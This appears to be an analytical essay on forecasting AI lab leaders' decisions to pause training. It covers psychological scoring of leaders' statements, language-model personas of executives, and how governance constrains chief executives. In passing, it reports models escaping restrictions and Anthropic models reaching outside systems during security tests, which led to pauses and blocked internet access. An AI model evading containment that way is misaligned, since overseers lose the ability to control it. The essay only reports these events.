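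Suppose a coder reads several interviews with a hypothetical lab leader. The coder finds 20 statements the leader made about herself or her company, 14 of them cooperative, and 30 she made about other people, 12 of them cooperative.

I-1 = (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.40

P-1 = (12 − 18) ÷ 30 = −0.20

P-4 = 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.40

White labels a score of 0.25 on P-1 or I-1 "somewhat" and 0.50 "definitely". So this leader thinks other people are somewhat hostile, prefers to cooperate with them anyway, and sees herself as having a fair amount of control. Comparing her with politicians changes this interpretation. The other figures here are averages from Dyson and Parent.

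| | Invented lab leader | Putin | 11 major-power leaders | 5 rogue-state leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 (friendliness of others) | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| I-1 (own cooperation) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| P-4 (control) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Politicians mostly describe their own conduct as cooperative, so her I-1 of 0.40, which looked cooperative by itself, is closer to the rogue leaders' average than to the mainstream leaders' average. She also sees other people more negatively than either group does and has a stronger sense of control.

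The theory suggests that in a crisis she would suspect other people's motives. If a rival proposed that both companies pause, she might look for a trick. She would still tend to begin with an offer or an appeal, and she would act early because she thinks the outcome depends on her. Another index, flexibility, is one minus the gap between the cooperative and hostile shares of her statements about herself. Hers is 1 − (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.60, compared with an average of 0.40 for the major-power leaders. The theory would therefore predict that she would turn hostile fairly readily if others rejected her offer.

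None of this settles whether she would halt a training run. The scale runs from conflict to cooperation, and a halt isn't clearly either, since a company can stop its own work without acting toward anyone else. The scale is better suited to predicting whether a lab will obey or defy a government. P-4 has a similar problem, because a chief executive whom reporters keep asking about her own company will make many statements about "we", which will raise her score for control whether or not she feels in control.

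Fifty statements are also far too few. If her 20 statements about herself were a random sample of everything she says, the margin of error on her I-1 would be about 0.4 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. With 2,000 statements, the margin would be about 0.04. Dyson and Parent had a database of more than a million words from sixteen years of Putin's foreign policy speeches and interviews, up to the end of 2016.

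They used it to address a dispute among Western observers over whether Putin was a rogue or a fairly ordinary leader of a great power. On P-1 he scored exactly the same as the mainstream leaders. He was far more aggressive when he talked about terrorism, but you can't see this in the overall average. The average also covers 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, so a leader can have mainstream scores and still do something very far outside the mainstream.

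Post assumed that character stays much the same through adult life. Scores let researchers check whether a leader's stated beliefs also stay the same. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, coded 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton, each at least 1,500 words long. They found few changes over time, though Bush's view of the political world was more hostile in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, than in his other years. Carter's scores had changed more. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, both his view of the Soviet Union and his approach to it shifted. If a shock can change a leader's stated beliefs, a profile made before a crisis may be out of date during it.

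### How a leader connects viewpoints

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text distinguishes several viewpoints and connects them. It measures the structure of a leader's reasoning, so two people with opposite opinions can get the same score. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) divides it into differentiation, which is recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or aspect of a question, and integration, which is seeing how they are connected, for instance through a trade-off.

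These invented statements about pausing a training run show the main levels:

- **Score of 1:** "Pausing is absolutely the wrong decision, and everyone serious agrees."
- **Score of 3:** "A pause would give the safety team time to find the fault, but it would also delay medical research that relies on the model."
- **Score of 5:** "Every extra week of pausing finds fewer faults and costs the researchers more, so we have to trade safety against delay, and two weeks looks about right."
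- **Score of 7:** "The right length of pause depends on how fast we find faults, how close our rivals are and how far the public trusts us, and each of these affects the others, so our rule is to stay stopped while another week removes more risk than it creates, and to revise that rule as trust and competition change."

A speaker who scores 1 accepts only one view as legitimate. A speaker who scores 3 recognizes two legitimate considerations but doesn't connect them, and one who scores 5 weighs them against each other. At 7, the speaker uses a general principle to explain how several trade-offs fit together. Coders give a 2, 4 or 6 when the speaker implies the next level but doesn't spell it out.

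Coders usually score individual paragraphs. They draw at least five at random for each leader and occasion, and average the scores. Some phrases can suggest a score, such as "absolutely" for a 1 or "on the other hand" for a 3, but no phrase is enough to justify one. Trainees qualify when their scores correlate with an expert's at 0.85 or better, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and most need repeated practice to reach that level.

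Complexity scores vary with circumstances much more than the clinical view of character would suggest. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania, after his army had shrunk and supplies had run low. His score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. People also tend to score lower in speech than in writing, and lower when they are short of time. An analyst who compared Amodei's long essays with Altman's interviews might mostly be measuring the difference between essays and interviews.

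A high complexity score doesn't mean that a leader has good judgement. Neville Chamberlain's statements about Nazi Germany were more complex than Winston Churchill's, and most historians think Churchill was right. Complexity also doesn't indicate which way someone will decide. A lab leader who scored 1 might halt everything at once or refuse to consider a halt.

Philip Tetlock's work on conflicts between values may be more useful to a forecaster. He found that people reason in more complex ways when two things they care about conflict, and more simply when only one of them matters to them. In one experiment, moderate liberals reasoned in the most complex way when he asked whether they would pay higher taxes to help the poor, and moderate conservatives did so when he asked about higher taxes for defence. So if an executive discusses most subjects in a complex way but is always simple about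 delay, she may care little about one of the two values at stake. The analyst would still need to read the text to find out which.

### Counting motives

David Winter, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed a way to score motives in which coders mark each phrase that expresses one of three concerns. Achievement imagery is about doing something well or first ("We built the first model that could do this"). Affiliation imagery is about friendship and warmth ("I miss working with that team"). Power imagery is about affecting, controlling or impressing other people ("We made the regulators back down").

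The coder divides each count by the length of the text. Suppose the invented lab leader's interviews run to 6,000 words and contain 24 achievement images, 6 affiliation images and 18 power images. Her rates are 4, 1 and 3 per thousand words. Winter then converts each rate to a scale on which the comparison group has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If comparable executives average 2.5 achievement images per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 0.75, her rate of 4 is two standard deviations above the mean, so her achievement score is 70.

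According to Winter's theory, people high in achievement motivation adjust their plans when the evidence changes, but become frustrated when others can block them. People high in power motivation are more ready to take forceful action. People high in affiliation motivation tend to cooperate with people they like and become defensive with people they don't. This leader would probably respond well to a technical argument for a pause and badly to a board that overruled her.

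Researchers can also use motive scores to test claims like the reporters' claim that Clinton needed to be liked. If the reporters were right, his affiliation score should have been high compared with other politicians'. A low score would not have proved them wrong, since Winter's count includes only what a person puts into words, but they would have needed other evidence.

### When a program does the counting

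Hand coding is slow. By the late 1990s Hermann had profiled about 200 leaders, reading the transcripts herself. Her doctoral student Michael Young then wrote a program, Profiler Plus, to apply the coding rules automatically. According to the Maxwell School, she and her students have collected data on more than 700 leaders since 1999. The program can also score operational codes, and White used it on Trump's speeches, interviews and tweets.

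Human coders never agree completely. Walker and colleagues trained theirs for about six hours, until they reached 90% agreement, and kept checking them against one another afterwards. That is good agreement, but some of it could be due to chance. If a leader's I-1 is 0.60, the average for the major powers, 80% of his statements about himself are cooperative. Two coders who assigned plus and minus signs at random in that proportion would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For the sign alone, 90% agreement is a little over two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Walker's coders also had to choose among six categories, so they would have agreed less often by chance.

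A program codes the same passage the same way every time. Dyson and Parent count this as a major advantage because it removes the human coder's idiosyncrasies. But a program can also be consistently wrong. If its dictionary lists "fight" as a hostile deed, it may code "we are fighting cancer" as aggression each time an executive says it, and more text will not correct the error. A useful measure of agreement would compare the program's coding with that of trained people on the same passages, ideally passages about technology.

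Scores from a program also need a comparison group that the same program has scored. If graduate students scored the presidents, part of the gap between a lab leader and the average president may come from differences in how the program and the students score.

A language model could take more of the context into account. It would probably not score the sentence about cancer as an attack on anyone, and an analyst could try using it to measure integrative complexity, which a word list handles badly. But it would bring back some of the problems that fixed rules were meant to remove. The same model can score a paragraph differently each time, and its developer can withdraw it before anyone repeats the study. If the model can identify Altman as the speaker, his reputation may affect the score. Many of the best models also come from the companies whose leaders an analyst would want to profile.

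Analysts can reduce these risks by removing names, using the same model version and instructions throughout, and running each passage several times. They could also require the model to qualify as human trainees do, by reaching 0.85 agreement with an expert's scores on passages it has not seen before.

### Scores for AI executives' own texts

At least one researcher has applied fixed scoring rules to what AI executives write. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined how far they express excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk and several investors. From that list, he chose the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025.

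He coded the texts sentence by sentence. Some codes mark trust in technology, such as a promise of utopia or a claim that technology drives all progress. Others mark the opposite, such as a proposal to deal with a risk through law. A third group covers how writers respond to concerns about AI, including by dismissing them. He gave the more central ideas double weight and adjusted for length, which gave each text one total for the doctrine and one against it. He then calculated two scores from these totals.

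Adherence = total for − total against

Balance = the smaller total ÷ (total for + total against)

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that overvalue efficiency, or three and two per thousand words. The first kind counts double, so the two kinds contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Responses to concerns add 2, for a total of 10. If the total against the doctrine is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 0.33, which he would describe as favouring the doctrine in a moderately balanced way.

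The executives differed widely. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was among the texts most strongly in favour, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most strongly against. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged risks, then justified them, played them down or proposed a technological remedy. In the other, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risks.

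This careful description of rhetoric can help a forecaster identify claims that are too common to be informative. If nearly every executive mentions risk and then moves on to a technical solution, doing so reveals little about whether a particular executive would pause. Post's label "narcissistic" was also too widely applicable to be informative.

Pérez-Urbina offers the scores as a guide to which passages deserve close reading, not as a measure of beliefs, and warns that a writer's score may change with the audience and the occasion. Altman went from moderately to extremely in favour within a year, and Amodei's low score came from remarks about a safety policy, where caution was the subject. Two texts per person are too few to distinguish a change of mind from a change of topic. Musk and Hassabis are missing because neither had published a long enough text of the right kind.

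The study also includes no lab decisions. Altman's essay and Amodei's remarks would have misled a forecaster in August 2026, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. That is only one occasion, and Pérez-Urbina had made no such prediction. Making one would require estimating how much an extra point of adherence lowers the chance of a pause, and seven authors and three incidents are too few for that.

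## The case for having a language model play the leader

The CIA has a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a January 2025 New York Times report that also ran in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The agency spent two years developing it to help with the kind of work that Post's unit did by hand.

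Nobody outside the agency knows how accurate the chatbot is. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it for being quick and cheap to deploy, but the report gives no test results. Nover noted in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA had also not disclosed the underlying technology or whether contractors were involved. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. The agency does not appear to have published any accuracy figures since.

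An analyst who knows that a lab leader scores 0.40 for cooperation still has to guess whether the leader would halt a training run. The analyst can put that question directly to a language model playing the leader, then change one detail at a time, such as whether a rival has already paused, the board is split, or a regulator has called. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* makes a similar case for research on chief executives, who are hard to recruit for studies and have strong reasons to present themselves well.

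### From a pile of texts to a probability

The first step is to collect what the leader has said. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) did this for the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. They gathered speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts for 17 of its 19 members, and a language model split these into 24,333 short passages, each with a speaker and usually a date. The chair had 9,855 passages and the newest regional bank president had 83. They dropped any passage whose speaker was ambiguous, a rule that would exclude much of what OpenAI publishes as "we".

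The next step is to add a profile. Helm and Dassori wrote a biography of each member and gave it to the model as standing instructions. Other researchers add psychological scores. The prompt can be simple. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) gives a model the name and profile of a Supreme Court justice, the facts of a case and the argument so far, and asks for the justice's next remark. For a lab leader, the equivalent of the case facts would be what the company knew about an incident at the time.

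Most records are too long to fit in a prompt, so software can search them for the few passages closest in meaning to each question. In the Federal Reserve study, a program tried to identify which member was speaking from a persona's answer. It succeeded 13% of the time when the personas had only a biography and 48% of the time when they also had three of these passages, compared with 6% by chance.

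Fine-tuning, an alternative to prompting, trains the model further on examples of people's choices so that it learns how a profile relates to a decision. No leader has made enough crisis decisions to train a model on, so researchers train it on many people's choices and then give it the profile of the leader they want to forecast.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the last step is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 70 of 100 runs end in a pause, the analyst might report a 70% chance of one, but that figure measures the model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had a model play finance chiefs and asked it each question three times. Only about 4% of the variation in its answers came from differences between repeated runs. More runs would have averaged out that 4% but not the errors that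 the runs shared.

An analyst can correct for this by checking the counts against past cases. Suppose that on each of 50 earlier questions, nine runs in ten ended in a pause, and the real leaders paused in 30 of those cases. The next time nine runs in ten end in a pause, the forecast should be 60%. No frontier lab has had close to 50 publicly known incidents of this kind. Without them, an analyst can at least reword the question, change the documents and try other models. If any of these changes flips the answer, the forecast shouldn't be close to 0% or 100%.

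### Real votes and real interest rates

Politicians are convenient subjects because they make many decisions on the record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested language-model personas against 27,770 real votes by 710 named members on 47 proposals in 2024. The model received each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group, along with speeches about the proposal with names and parties removed. It then voted for or against the proposal, or abstained.

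Kreutner and colleagues used the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both the votes a model misses and the ones it predicts wrongly. Always predicting "for" scores 0.666, since 77% of the real votes were in favour. The best model scored 0.793.

Most of what the persona contributed seems to have come from party membership. In a separate test, a smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full description. For a lab leader, the nearest thing to a party is probably the company, so a persona of Hassabis that relied mainly on his working for Google would forecast Google's behavior.

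The best model also predicted almost no abstentions, although members abstained in about 6% of votes. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that a real member may abstain when party and group disagree, while a model faces no consequences for offending either. A chief executive whose investors and safety team disagree might also seek a compromise, such as pausing one kind of training, and a model playing that executive could fail to predict it for the same reason.

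Helm and Dassori also tried to predict real decisions, although a committee made them. They gave their personas the latest figures for inflation, unemployment and interest rates, asked them policy questions, and measured how far the answers leaned towards raising or cutting rates. An index built from those answers predicted the outcome of meetings (raise, hold or cut) with 69% accuracy from 2022 to 2025, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common outcome. At eight meetings a year, that is about 22 of 32 meetings instead of 15.

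A harder comparison is with a rule that always predicts the committee will repeat its previous decision. Going by the committee's published decisions, this rule would have been right at 25 of the 32 meetings. It needed no personas and predicted the next meeting better than the index did. But the rule misses every turning point, and the index may still have been useful for anticipating those, because it tended to move about nine months ahead of the interest rate.

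### Questionnaires and invented dilemmas

The study of virtual top managers began by giving a questionnaire about moral values to personas of 25 pharmaceutical and biotechnology chief executives. The real executives never filled it in, so the researchers compared the personas' answers with moral scores that software had extracted from the executives' texts. Personas that had been given those scores reproduced them fairly well on four of the five dimensions, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.67, which mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. The study did not test any executive's decisions.

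Personas given only the executives' own words did not reliably match the scoring software's results, and personas given both the words and the scores matched less well than those given the scores alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict Amodei's answers by giving a model his essays. But the scores could also be wrong, and only the executives' own answers could show whether the personas or the scores were closer to the truth.

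The researchers then gave 181 personas six hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and compared the results with those of 307 ordinary people. The people who cared more about harm were less willing to make the sacrifice (a correlation of −0.21), but among the personas the correlation was about zero. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* interprets this as a sign of how calculating executives are. But no executive took the test, and badly made personas could have produced the same result.

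In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that a psychological profile can help. They fine-tuned a small model on data from volunteers who had completed a long set of personality questionnaires. The model had to predict what the volunteers said they had done in real situations, such as when a manager pressed them to break a rule, and what they said they would do in hypothetical ones. The volunteers were not public figures.

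The model chose correctly in 48% of scenarios it had not seen in training when given five traits, and in 62% when given 20. Most of these scenarios had five possible answers. Further traits made almost no difference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the researchers only prompted, stayed at about 46% however many traits it received.

Applying this to lab leaders has two problems. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on new scenarios but not new people, so it may have trained on the same volunteers' other answers, and 20 traits may have been enough to recognise someone. An outside analyst also can't ask Altman to fill in the questionnaires and would have to estimate his traits from interviews, so any mistakes would carry over into the prediction.

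*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a crisis, but it had no named leaders. Six language models faced the same hypothetical choices as groups of American MBA students, acting for governments, companies and other organisations in four simulations, including a confrontation over Greenland and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

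This is a bad sign for forecasting a crisis that lasts more than a day, but the set-up may explain part of the drop. The students heard the results of the first round before they chose again, while a model given the published prompt has to decide both rounds in one answer.

### Reputation, sameness and hindsight

A model asked to play Altman has probably read far more about him than by him. If journalists have portrayed him as a seller, the persona may simply repeat that portrayal. Biographical detail can make this hard to notice. Kreutner and colleagues found that their personas sometimes used facts from a politician's life to give plausible reasons for a vote the politician had not cast.

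A model's own habits can also affect how it plays a leader. In the simulations, the six models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly about stability and cooperation. This habit could make every lab leader look likely to join a pause. When the researchers in the European study replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite side, personas from the far left and far right, whose real votes differed most from the model's default, tended to change their votes more than centrists did. An executive with unusual views may therefore be especially hard to imitate.

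Researchers can check for caricature by giving Altman's persona Amodei's documents while keeping Altman's name. If the answers barely change, the model is relying on Altman's reputation. A test of style won't reveal this. Helm and Dassori's personas completed members' sentences so convincingly that a program had trouble telling the completions from the originals, but a persona can sound like someone and still predict the wrong decision.

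Personas also tend to be more alike than the people they represent. Graham and colleagues compared their model's answers with 6,075 survey responses in which finance chiefs had rated their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. In a typical quarter, the model's answers were 75% as spread out as the real ones. The figure was 26% for people answering the survey for the first time and 90% for people whose earlier answers the model was given.

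A person's own history restores much of the variety, but in that study the history was up to 12 earlier answers to the same question. A model playing Altman in a containment failure would instead have the two halts of 2026 and many interviews. It may fall back on what a typical chief executive would do, which is least helpful when the leader is about to do something unusual.

Hindsight is the most serious problem when researchers test personas on the past. A model may predict OpenAI's September pause because it has read about it. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) examined this problem by having language models run an imaginary technology company through nine eras, starting in 1990. In each historical era, the models were supposed to use only a dated briefing. A judge, played by the same model, then scored the company's decision against what had really happened and gave a separate mark out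 of 10 for avoiding hindsight.

The total scores rose over the historical eras in all four runs, but higher totals tended to go with worse marks for avoiding hindsight, with a correlation of −0.58 across 24 eras. The company may have been learning, or the models may have scored better on later eras because they knew more about them. Ghosh couldn't separate learning from recall, and four runs in which a model marked its own work are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

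Ghosh also found that a briefing can leak the future even when it contains no later facts. In one run, the briefing for January 1990 highlighted a proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory where the World Wide Web began. The proposal dated from 1989, so it was admissible, but few people at the time would have picked it out. An analyst assembling a file on Altman today to "predict" the September pause could make the same mistake by picking out his remarks about caution.

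Researchers have tried several ways to keep a model from using knowledge of later events. Graham and colleagues told their model to ignore anything after each survey date. When that date was 14 February 2020, the model's optimism did not fall in anticipation of the pandemic, which is encouraging but covers only one quarter. They also used individual survey answers that had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. This defence isn't available for a lab's decision to pause, which is in the news within days. Kreutner and colleagues chose a model whose developer gave a training cutoff before the first vote, though they could not verify the date.

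Helm and Dassori restricted each persona to documents that were public before the date in question. But their underlying model came out in 2024, and its training data could have covered the rate rises of 2022 and 2023. Most of these personas ran on models that are now well behind the best. A current model might play a leader better, but its training data would also cover more of the leader's decisions.

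### Testing on events that have not happened

A clean test has to use future events. The researchers would fix the model version, the documents, the prompt and the number of runs, then publish a probability for each question before anyone knows the answer. If the model can search the web, they would need to save what it finds. Someone who had not seen the forecasts would decide how each question resolved. Ghosh proposes similar precautions for simulated companies, including a judge from a different model family, human raters and an invented history that no model could have been trained on.

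The test also needs to compare the persona's forecasts with the base rate, with a simple rule such as "the company will do what it did last time", and with forecasts from the same model given the same news but not asked to play anyone. The most revealing comparison might be with a persona of an unnamed chief executive of the same company. If that persona did as well as the persona of Amodei, then Amodei's record would have added nothing to the accuracy of the forecasts.

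Such a test would need about 180 independent questions to distinguish a persona that is right 70% of the time from a rule that is right 60% of the time, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Most of the questions would have to concern ordinary decisions, such as release dates, prices and positions on bills. The researchers could also include conditional questions about containment failures.

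## The case that office and incentives matter more than the person

Researchers who doubt that the person matters much think rivals, investors, the law and employees leave whoever runs a frontier lab with few real choices. They would therefore expect a persona of an unnamed chief executive to forecast Anthropic's decisions about as well as a persona of Amodei. An analyst who accepts this view should read the company's contracts and voting rules before the leader's essays.

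Lab leaders' statements in September 2026 fit this view well. Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. But *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh's article for Fortune, reports that the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry adopting them. In an interview that same week, Altman argued for pacing development, acknowledged that AI could escape human control, and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Reporters portray the two men as near opposites, yet both continued to compete in a race they said was dangerous.

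Anthropic took a similar position when it filed to sell shares in October. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would adopt the rest of its pacing plan only as part of an industry-wide effort. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, attributes the deadlock to distrust. Each chief executive thinks he is the safest person to hold the technology, so each treats stopping as handing it to somebody worse.

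### How different people reach the same decision

Leaders who sincerely differ in how much they value safety can still make the same decisions. Suppose a month's pause would set a lab back 10 units if it paused alone, and 2 if its rivals paused too. One leader values the added safety at 3 units and another at 9. Both would refuse to pause alone, and both would join a joint pause. A profiler who had measured their concern for safety perfectly would forecast no better than someone who knew only how far each kind of pause would set the lab back.

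Now suppose a model has escaped its restrictions, a week is enough to fix most of the problem, and stopping alone for that week means a loss of 5. The leader at 9 pauses and the leader at 3 does not, so personality matters here because the loss falls between their two values. This may be why OpenAI could stop alone for 11 days in September, although no frontier lab appears to have stopped alone for months. Three days after the incident that led to that pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, that would rule out racing no matter how much a lab would lose by stopping. His conduct suggests he would accept the loss from a two-week pause but not from a year-long one.

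Leaders may also resemble one another because of how people get and keep the job. Jessica Lessin of The Information, who has reported on technology companies for 20 years, writes that the most successful chief executives she has seen are more pragmatic than zealous. If zealots tend to lose their companies or their posts, those who remain will respond to incentives in similar ways. Lessin's view is one experienced reporter's impression, and she doesn't offer a count.

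The labs have sometimes made similar decisions even on details. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Anthropic had found its own models reaching outside systems during security tests, and on 9 October it ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Herbst. Both decisions were predictable without a profile of either lab's leader, because cutting the connection is the obvious remedy once a model has misused it.

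### What changed when national leaders died

Whether leaders matter at all is hard to test, because leaders rarely change at random. Voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, for instance, so a change of president may result from a change in the economy instead of causing it. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

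For "Do Leaders Matter?", Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and found 105 who had died in office. They dropped the 28 assassinations, which might have had political or economic causes, and the cases where growth data were missing or two deaths came too close together, which left 57 deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

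Some of the changes were dramatic. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. But growth barely moved after many of the other deaths, and it also swings for reasons unrelated to leaders. So Jones and Olken calculated how large the changes were compared with each country's ordinary fluctuations:

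J = average of (squared change in growth ÷ squared change expected from ordinary fluctuation)

If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.312. The excess over 1 gives an estimate of how much leaders matter, assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, and each comparison period lasted 5 years:

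effect of a leader = √((1.312 − 1) × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5

A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is a large effect. The effect disappeared in a check that moved the dates back five or six years, to periods when no leader had died.

The effect came from autocracies, where the same calculation gave 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in countries without political parties and none in countries with them. The effect was also much stronger where there was no legislature. These subgroups are small, so the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies, but the pattern fits the idea that leaders matter when no one can block their decisions.

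Jones and Olken's study is good evidence that replacing an unconstrained leader makes a difference, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted what would change. Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted the direction. Jones and Olken also looked at wars, which are closer to crisis decisions than growth is. They found no unusual change after leaders died, but wars are so rare that the test could easily have missed a real change.

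Their result also depends on the successor being different from the predecessor. If every lab would replace its chief executive with someone who thinks the same way, a death or dismissal would change nothing, even if the chief executive personally made every decision. An outsider could not distinguish that from a job in which the holder has no choice, but a forecaster doesn't need to, because a profile of the chief executive adds nothing in either case.

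### How much of a company's performance is the chief executive's

Management researchers have a similar debate about the "CEO effect", which Quigley et al. (2021) define as the share of variation in company performance that differences between chief executives explain, after accounting for context. Researchers typically take the yearly results of many companies and divide the variation among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. If a company's results change sharply whenever it replaces its chief executive and stay steady in between, the estimated CEO effect is large.

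Fitza (2014), in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, argued that the method counts luck as skill. Carrier Management (2015) reported that he used data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012. Chief executives stayed about four years on average, too short for good and bad luck to even out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Good luck’ has more impact on company performance than CEO’s ability*.

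Chance alone can produce a large apparent CEO effect. Suppose thousands of companies have yearly results that are pure chance, and each has five chief executives who serve four years apiece. Even after averaging over four years, differences between tenures would account for a quarter of the variation. A simple calculation would credit about 5% of all variation to the companies and 20% to the chief executives, although the executives had no influence. An effect estimated from real companies means little unless it is larger than the one chance would produce.

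Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza had substantially overstated the role of chance. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much tenures of a given length would differ through luck alone and attributes only the excess to chief executives. Luck that lasts several years can still distort the estimate, because a boom that coincides with one person's tenure looks like that person's achievement. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, answered that his conclusion still holds under the better methods if the assumptions about chance are realistic.

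The size of the effect is unsettled, but some evidence suggests that it varies with circumstances. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) concluded that American chief executives had become more influential over the decades since the Second World War, and earlier studies had found that the effect differs between countries. The differences between countries would be harder to explain if the effect were entirely luck.

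However, profit is the wrong outcome to measure when predicting a pause. A chief executive might personally decide every release and halt even if the company's profit depended mostly on the price of chips. The CEO effect on profit would then be close to zero, but a good profile of the executive would still help predict those decisions. A more useful study would compare companies' decisions on similar problems before and after a change of chief executive. Nobody could do that for frontier labs yet, because most still have the leaders they had when ChatGPT came out.

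### Who can overrule whom

Managerial discretion is the range of actions a chief executive can take without owners, the law, staff or rivals stopping them. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea in 1987 to reconcile the view that chief executives matter with the view that they hardly do, arguing that their influence depends on how much discretion they have. The same person can have wide discretion over one decision and little over another, so it helps to consider pausing training separately from releasing a model. The table covers formal power inside each company as of late 2026, but governments and courts could intervene at any of them.

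| Lab and leader | Who could reverse a pause | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | The directors, by replacing him | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | The directors, by replacing him | The directors, most of whom a trust elects |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Nobody he can't outvote | Nobody he can't outvote |
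| xAI (Musk) | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI under conditions it agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, according to a Chinese technology report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Altman can therefore hold a model back but needs the committee's consent to release one, so his record should be a better guide to OpenAI's pauses than to its releases.

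How often the committee would refuse is uncertain. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the arrangement, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A forecaster of OpenAI's next release might learn more from profiling him and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, than from profiling Altman again.

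Investors have no such veto, but OpenAI will need them when it sells shares. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if it kept the shares from selling at a good price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but the public has almost no say in how the company is run. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes. Amodei does not control the special share alone, because he needs three of the other six founders for a majority. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the public vote.

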